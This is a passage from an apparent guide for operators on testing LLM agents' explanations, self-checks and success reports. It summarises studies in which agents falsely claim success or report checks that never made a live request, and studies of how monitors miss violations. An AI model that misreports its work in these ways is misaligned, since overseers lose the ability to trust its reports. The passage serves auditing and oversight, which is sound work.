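Replaying a decision with a changed input can test the reasons an agent gives, but not its reports of what it did. To check a claim such as "I ran the tests", the operator needs a record of the command and its output.

Many sentences report an action and also give it as a reason. "I approved the payment because I compared the bank details with the last invoice" claims that a comparison took place and that it affected the decision. The operator should first look for the comparison in the log. If the agent never opened the last invoice, the explanation is false and there is no need to test whether the comparison affected the decision.

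Reports of success can be almost worthless as evidence. An independent developer had two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, operate a web browser on four tasks, with 20 runs of each task per model. After each of the 160 runs, a program compared the state of the page with a success condition that the developer had fixed in advance and hidden from the agent. The table shows how many runs in each set of 20 ended with a false claim of success:

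| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Create a given number of elements | 18 | 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 | 19 |
| Delete elements until one remains | 12 | 2 |

Agents ended 91 of the 160 runs with a false claim of success and never reported a failure. An operator who read only the reports would have seen no difference between the login task, which both models always completed, and the controls task, which they almost always failed.

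The agents could report some problems. In separate runs, the developer ended the login session halfway through, and Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 cases. Obvious failures may be easier for agents to report than subtle ones. The developer wrote and ran the test alone, and nobody has repeated it. With only four tasks, the overall rate is weak evidence about other agents, but the gap between the reports and the pages is too large to be due to chance.

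A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, falsely reported success in 34 of 89 attempts at the login task. It would log in, correctly note that a "Logout" link showed the login had worked, and then click that link. After logging itself out, it cited the "Login" link that had reappeared as evidence of success. When the developer added three other links above "Logout", the model made no false reports in 26 further runs. The link's position had affected the click, although the model had cited only the link's presence in its stated reason.

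#### When an agent checks its own work

An agent may truthfully report that it tested its work and still be wrong about the result. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They proceeded as follows:

1. LLM judges read each transcript and found the first point at which the agent had a complete solution.
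2. The judges recorded whether the agent then checked that solution and whether its check exposed an error.
3. The researchers repeated the recorded commands in a fresh environment up to that point and ran the official test on the result. They excluded runs that they could not reconstruct.
4. They compared the official result with the agent's own check, and looked at whether the agent went on to fix any error.

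The agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of cases. When a check flagged an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and when a check flagged no error, the solution was correct 51.52% of the time. The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, and this rate ranged from 23.65% to 75.68% across models.

The 51.52% partly reflects how hard the tasks were. Together with the other averages, it implies that only about three in ten first solutions were correct. If nine in ten had been correct and the checks had been equally good, a solution that passed would have been correct about 95% of the time. An operator therefore can't interpret "all checks passed" without knowing how often the agent gets this kind of task right.

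Self-checking still helped, and accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points from the first complete solution to the final one. The log entry for a passed check shows only that the check ran and passed, so anyone relying on it also has to ask whether the check could have caught the error.

### Reviewing the evidence from a whole run

A reviewer who wants to answer that question may have to compare entries from many parts of a long log. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to measure how well LLMs do this. The LLM acts as a monitor, looking for decisions that a user ought to verify and citing the evidence for them. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 cases from software engineering:

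- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a task description, 484 in all. The monitor has to notice behaviour in the finished code that the remaining description never specified.
- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to each program that contradict its documentation but pass all its existing tests. For example, a scoring program might accept answers with a similar meaning where the documentation requires an exact match.
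- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

They also tested a way of preparing the material, called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). Ordinary code, with no LLM, groups related pieces of a log or program into behaviours, such as a request, the action that followed and the response. It then links related groups and keeps a reference from each piece to its source. The monitor reads the resulting graph instead of the raw material.

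EBG helped across eight models, but performance remained modest. In the real sessions, monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases with the raw log and 37% to 61% with EBG, and every model improved. Two LLM judges also scored how well each monitor described the decision that the user had objected to, and the best average was about 0.52 out of 1.

Better access to the evidence may not raise these scores much further. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors that used EBG. The monitor had the relevant evidence in every failure in the real sessions, and in 69% to 81% of failures in the other two parts. The monitors had mostly failed to recognise what the evidence meant.

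The main tests always contained something to find, so Sun and colleagues ran a separate test for false alarms. In each part of the benchmark, half of the 100 cases contained a decision worth raising and half did not. With EBG, the results for real sessions were:

| Monitor | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

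GPT-5.6 Luna had a high detection rate, but only because it flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed almost half of the cases. If 10 sessions in 100 contained a decision worth raising, GLM-5.3 would flag about 20 of the 100, and only five of those flags would be right.

Sun and colleagues also added EBG-based reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with the reviews and once without. In one task, Codex reported that its check of an external service had passed, but the check had reused a stored response and made no live request. With the review, Codex inspected the record, found the stored response and reported that the live connection had not been tested. A log that showed only "4 of 4 checks passed" would have supported the false report.

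Another of the tasks resembles the payment example. Codex compared two methods for training a model, trying one setting for the standard method and 167 for the alternative, and then recommended the alternative. Each trial was legitimate, but the comparison was unfair, and only someone who counted the trials across the whole run could see that. In the run with the review, Codex found a similar imbalance and said that the extra search might explain the gain. These five cases show how such a review can work, but one pair of runs per task is too few to show how often it would.

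### Checks that the agent cannot influence

A short program can provide the payment agent's missing safeguard by adding up payments to one supplier after every payment. This is arithmetic, so it doesn't need a monitor with good judgement. But when an agent has to follow hundreds of externally written rules, someone has to decide which of them a program can check. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether LLMs can make that decision and found that they often can't.

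Four models agreed almost perfectly on easy cases but not on conditions from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, they tended to make the same mistake, classifying questions that require judgement as ones a program could settle. This is more dangerous than the opposite error because a reviewer never sees a rule that has been assigned to a program.

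One of the rules forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can't check compliance just by reading the field, because the agent writes the field itself, and a value of true is only the agent's claim that it obtained consent.

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER (corroborate-then-verify). Several models first nominate conditions that they all think a program can settle. For each condition, an LLM then drafts a check, which has to meet four requirements:

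1. It does more than hand the original question back to a model.
2. It reads only fields that the agent cannot write, such as a timestamp from the bank.
3. Its result changes for at least one edit to the value of a field.
4. Its result stays the same when someone rewords the record without changing its meaning.

If a check fails any of these requirements, the condition goes to a judge. The third and fourth resemble the tests of a self-explanation, but Rhodes applies them to the check instead of the agent.

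Requiring unanimous agreement alone would have sent 41 of the 73 conditions to a program, seven of them wrongly. COVER's requirements sent only 20, three of them wrongly. The share sent correctly rose from 82.9% to 85.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few conditions. COVER removed 27.4% of the calls to a judge, compared with 56.2% for agreement alone, and Rhodes acknowledges that it missed the target he had set for it. The test used 36 invented records, so COVER's performance on real logs is unknown.

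A check can also meet all four requirements and still cover only part of a rule. Rhodes found a rule with three separate obligations whose check covered only one of them. Confirming that a check covers the whole rule would again require a judge.

Restricting a check to fields the agent cannot write is useful even without the rest of the procedure. For the payment agent, a check could add up the amounts in the bank's ledger and look for a signature in a system that only managers can use. If the company's rule applied to payments "for the same purchase" and the agent entered the purchase number, the check would be unsafe, because the agent could put a different number on each payment. COVER can't supply a rule that nobody has written. If the company's only rule was the $10,000 limit per payment, a perfect check of that rule would pass all five payments.

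### Model checking as a source of ground truth

In a few settings, a program called a model checker can work out the consequences of every possible decision, which gives an exact standard for judging what an LLM says about them. The environment must be a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model that lists every possible state, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. The model checker can then calculate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal from any state, and how much each action would reduce it.

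*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses this to test LLMs that explain the decisions of other systems. An explanation such as "it moved left because moving right could lead to a trap" depends on facts about the environment. Gross and Spieker asked LLMs about such facts, including which action was best or worst in a given state and whether success was still possible, and compared the answers with the model checker's results.

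The study used seven small environments, including a slippery grid with holes, a stock-trading task and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. On questions selected to be difficult, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. On randomly selected questions, Gemma 3 1B did about as well as guessing.

A low score is a good reason to distrust a model's explanations in that environment, since the model gets the underlying facts wrong. A high score is weaker evidence for trusting them. Gross and Spieker point out that correct answers about the best action don't show that an LLM's wording reflects its own computation. Such answers also don't show why another system chose that action. For example, a system may move left for a poor reason in a state where left happens to be best.

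Gross and Spieker suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same LLMs where no formal model exists. That means extrapolating a long way, from a river-crossing puzzle to, for example, a payment agent that reads suppliers' emails. Nobody can list every email a supplier might send, or give the probability that a manager will reply by Friday. Most deployed agents also deal with free text, outside software and people, so they have no formal model to check against.

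An operator could still model a small part of the system. For the payment agent, the states might record only the total paid to a supplier and whether a manager has signed. If the operator asked whether the total could exceed $10,000 without a signature, a model checker would find that two payments of $9,000 would do it. But the operator would have to think of asking about the total, because checking each payment separately would reveal no problem.

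## Using the results to monitor, diagnose and escalate

Most operators have no formal model of their agent, so they have to find faults by testing its outputs and explanations. Every test costs money, and which one is worth running depends on whether the operator wants to watch trends, repair a fault or decide which cases to send to a person.

### Monitoring with a random sample

To monitor a component, the operator should pick decisions at random each day, before anyone reads the explanations, and run the full check on each one, scoring every factor on necessity and sufficiency. If reviewers read the explanations first, they will tend to choose the odd-looking ones and miss well-written ones that omit the deciding factor.

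The operator should track omissions separately for each factor. If 81 of the 140 explanations in a week's sample have an omission, and the omitted factor is age in 40 of them, a dashboard that counts citations will understate the influence of age, however many decisions it covers.

Citation rates should also be calculated only among the prompts that contain the cited category, as Pawar and colleagues did for risk categories. Suppose jailbreak attempts appear in 400 of a day's prompts and the component cites them in 200, while requests for illegal advice appear in 20 and it cites them in all 20. The raw counts make jailbreak attempts look ten times as important, although the component cites requests for illegal advice twice as often when they are present.

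If omissions are rare and citation rates follow the measured scores, the team can keep using citation counts for every decision and keep the sample running in case that changes. If the component keeps omitting the same factor, the team should ignore the counts for that factor and use its measured scores from the sample. A small change in the omission rate may be due to chance. When the true rate is 58%, the figure for 140 explanations will usually fall between 50% and 66%, so if the rate moves from 58% to 64%, the team should collect another week of data rather than change the prompt.

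The check will miss some omissions. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had a similar problem when it used a monitor to count cheating attempts in its evaluations. It tested the monitor on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much the monitor missed, and it presents its counts as lower bounds. An operator could collect 20 omissions that someone has confirmed by editing fields in groups, then count how many the routine check finds.

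### What a day of checks costs

Suppose the advisor component makes 1,000 decisions a day and each call costs one cent, somewhat more than Frohn's estimate for shorter inputs. A full check takes 108 calls for the 18 fields plus 20 reruns of the unchanged profile. Checking only the three cited fields takes 18 calls plus the same 20 reruns. The blank-profile control adds almost no calls, because the same set of runs can be used for every client.

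| Plan | Decisions checked per day | Calls per decision | Calls per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of every decision | 1,000 | 128 | 128,000 | $1,280 |
| Cited fields only, every decision | 1,000 | 38 | 38,000 | $380 |
| Full check of 20 random and 30 high-stakes decisions | 50 | 128 | 6,400 | $64 |

The component costs $10 a day to run, so fully checking every decision would cost 128 times as much as making the decisions. Reviewing the results might cost more than the calls. At the omission rate that Pawar and colleagues found for advisors under necessity, 1,000 full checks a day would flag about 576 omissions. If a person spent five minutes on each, the review would take 48 hours of work every day, compared with about two and a half hours for the 50 decisions in the third plan.

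Checking only the cited fields is a poor compromise because it costs about six times as much as the third plan and can't detect an omission. The group test, which removes all three cited fields together, is a better way to cover every decision. It costs $30 a day with three runs per decision, and any recommendation that doesn't change deserves a closer look. The test misses an uncited field that mattered only in combination with the cited ones.

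The third plan is the sensible choice for most operators. After 30 days the random part contains 600 decisions, and if none of them had a fault, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.5%. The operator should draw the 20 random cases from all 1,000 decisions and report them separately from the 30 high-stakes cases, which can't be used to estimate the overall rate. The operator should define "high-stakes" using the client's record, such as assets above $5 million or retirement within a year, and never using the explanation.

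These figures depend heavily on the number of factors. A prompt with four risky passages needs 24 test calls and 20 reruns, so a full check of 1,000 such prompts would cost $440 at the same price per call.

### Testing the named factor before changing a prompt

To diagnose a fault, a developer checks the decision that went wrong. For example, the component matched the 62-year-old student with a specialist in young clients, citing her financial goals and contact preference. Before rewriting the instructions about goals, the developer runs her unchanged profile 20 times and gets the specialist 19 times. When the developer changes her financial goals, the specialist still appears in 19 of 20 runs, so rewriting those instructions probably wouldn't help.

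The developer then changes each of the other 17 fields three times, and occupation stands out. When the developer replaces "student" with "retired teacher", the specialist appears in only 2 of 20 further runs. The whole investigation takes 111 calls and costs $1.11.

If changing her goals had changed the match, the developer could reasonably have started with the goals, but would still have had to test the repair. In the randomNum case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, misleading parameter names caused the error, but adding a comment to explain the names hardly reduced it. The developer should therefore test a new prompt on the original client, several other older students, and a random set of past clients whose matches were fine, in case the new prompt has made those matches worse.

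Results can be unclear in two ways. If no single field changes the match, either of two fields may be enough to produce it, and the developer should edit both together. If the unchanged profile produces the specialist in only 9 of 20 runs, the component's choice of advisor varies from run to run. One good run after a prompt change then doesn't show that the change helped, and the developer needs as many runs of the new prompt as of the old one.

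A pass does not show that the decision was accurate or fair. Pawar and colleagues did not assess either quality in the recommendations, and their test can't do so. If the component matched a client on her marital status and cited that as the reason, the explanation would pass, but the firm would still have to address the use of marital status.

### Escalation: explanations can add a review but not cancel one

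A routing rule can use an explanation to send a case to a person, but it should not let an explanation override another reason for review, such as a large sum, a missing record or reruns that give different results. For the prompt that combined swearing with a question about an overdose, the explanation cited only the swearing. A rule that checked the prompt itself for an overdose would still have sent the case to the nurse.

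The test to run here is a sufficiency test on every uncited factor that is supposed to trigger a review. With four risky passages, that takes at most 12 calls, few enough to run before the component's decision takes effect. If an uncited passage is enough to produce a high score, the case goes to a reviewer along with the measured scores. If none is, the case proceeds only if the other signals also raise no concern. An unclear result on a high-stakes case should count as a failure, because an unnecessary review usually does less harm than a missed emergency.

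#### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

The rule would matter less if reviewers could tell from an explanation when an answer was wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement of whether an answer was right. The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups, which differed in what came with the answer:

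| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The paper's own measure of false trust, in the last column, is highest for the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that those participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own. The summary moved both acceptance rates in the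 right direction, though by less than the two-sided explanation did. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a gap of 7 percentage points.

The high error rate in every group is much harder to dismiss. Participants accepted almost half of the wrong answers even when given arguments on both sides. An operator should not treat a reviewer's approval as strong evidence when the reviewer has little information beyond the explanation.

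Participants were also poor at judging which explanations were informative. They said the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, although a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

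Participants who said they knew an answer immediately had to give it before seeing the model's. They then judged 80.0% of the model's answers correctly when no explanation was shown, and none of the four kinds of explanation improved on that. The numbers were small, but they fit the precaution that a reviewer who can judge the case should record a view before reading the component's reasons.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports more favourable results. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without an LLM's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. The two studies need not conflict, because people become more accurate just by agreeing more often with a model that is usually right. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong, so agreeing more often did not make their participants more accurate.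 Cases that reach a reviewer are likely to include more errors than average, so Palod and colleagues' study is the better guide to escalation.

#### Whether explanations help an automated monitor

Some operators use a second LLM to explain an agent's actions as they happen, hoping to spot anything strange in the explanations. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* describes an audit of this setup using data from the German electricity grid. The auditors fed the agent manipulated readings that shifted its estimate by 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of 30 explanations, from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model, flagged the manipulation.

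With 30 cases, the true rate of flagging could still be almost 10%. The audit also used only one size of manipulation and did not compare the LLMs with a simple automatic detector. If a detector would also have missed a 0.9% shift, the result is better evidence about the size of the shift than about the explanations. The result is still a reason not to read a calm explanation as a sign that the inputs were sound.

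In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a monitoring model missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it was given only the agent's actions, and 51% when it was also given the agent's full reasoning (Exame, 2026). Exame also mentions experiments in which reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Because the reasoning can help or hinder, an operator can run the monitor both with and without it and review any case that either run flags. This requires a second set of calls and produces more false alarms.

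### Choosing when a person should decide

Many components also decide for themselves whether to act or to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat this as a comparison of two costs. A review costs $c_\ell$, the value of the reviewer's time. Acting costs nothing if the decision is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the decision is right, the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)c_w$, and the component should escalate when this is more than the cost of a review. That happens when p is below the threshold:

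$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

Suppose a review costs $15 and a wrong match costs the firm $60. The threshold for acting is p = 0.75. At p = 0.8, acting has an expected cost of $12, so the component should act. At p = 0.7, the expected cost is $18, so a review is cheaper. If the component overrates its own accuracy by 10 percentage points, it will act on every case with a true p of 0.65 or more, and the expected cost of acting at 0.65 is $21.

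DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. Each prompt included a hint with its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a high credit score got their loans. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

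This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would escalate more than half of their decisions even with a perfect hint. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Replacing one model with another could therefore empty the review queue or overload it, even if the cases stay the same.

The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable. The researchers inferred GPT-5-mini's estimates from how often it escalated without a hint. Its average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some decisions about toxic comments.

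The researchers then tried to bring two models into line with a threshold of 75%, by telling them that an error cost four times as much as a review, by giving them more room to reason, or both. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
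| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that show how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of a review. The trained model then chose correctly almost every time, including on a film-recommendation task it had not been trained on.

When the researchers removed the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. If the accuracy and costs are known, a line of ordinary code can make the same comparison without any training. The hard part is finding the accuracy, which an operator can estimate from past reviews. If reviewers agreed with 42 of the last 60 recommendations for business owners,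 p is about 0.7 and those clients should go to a person.

An explanation that passes its check should not raise that estimate, because the check tests whether the stated factors influenced the recommendation, not whether the recommendation was right. The study's cost model also covers only yes-or-no decisions with fixed, known costs, but a bad match may cost a firm far more with one client than with another.

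### Wording an audit finding

Pawar and colleagues advise treating an explanation as a set of testable claims and not as a verified account of why the model produced its output. An audit finding should keep to the claims that someone tested. It needs the exact model version and prompt, the input, the edits, the number of trials and the result of rerunning the unchanged input. For a pass, an auditor could write:

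> We tested the explanation that Model M (version of 5 March 2026, prompt version 12, default temperature) gave for recommending Reyes to client 417, which cited investible assets, age and financial goals. We replaced each of the client's 18 fields in turn with the value listed in the appendix. We also kept each field in turn while masking the other 17. We ran each edit three times. No uncited field scored higher than a cited field on either measure. Model M recommended Reyes in all 20 runs of the unchanged profile. For this client and these edits, its behaviour agreed with the explanation. We did not test how it reached the recommendation, whether the recommendation suited the client, or its explanations for other clients.

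The last sentence is there because readers tend to treat a pass as a general assurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a similar caution in its account of the model's alignment, explaining that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The version matters because a newer model can do worse on the behaviour being checked. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI's next system card, which reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A finding about the 5 March version of Model M should therefore lapse when the provider replaces that version.

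For a failure, the auditor could write:

> We tested the explanation that Model M (version of 5 March 2026, prompt version 12, default temperature) gave for matching client 902 with Advisor K. When asked for the three most influential fields, the model listed financial goals, contact preference and education. It chose Advisor K in 19 of 20 runs with the unchanged profile, and in 19 of 20 with the replacement financial goals listed in the appendix. When we changed the occupation from "student" to "retired teacher", it chose Advisor K in 2 of 20. Under these edits, occupation influenced the match more than financial goals did, but the explanation did not list occupation.

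This wording leaves open whether her financial goals had any influence, because another field could carry the same information and preserve the match. It also does not accuse the model of lying, since the test does not measure intent. If an auditor wrote "the real reason was her occupation", anyone who found a second field with the same effect could challenge that claim, but the counts of 19 and 2 would still be correct.
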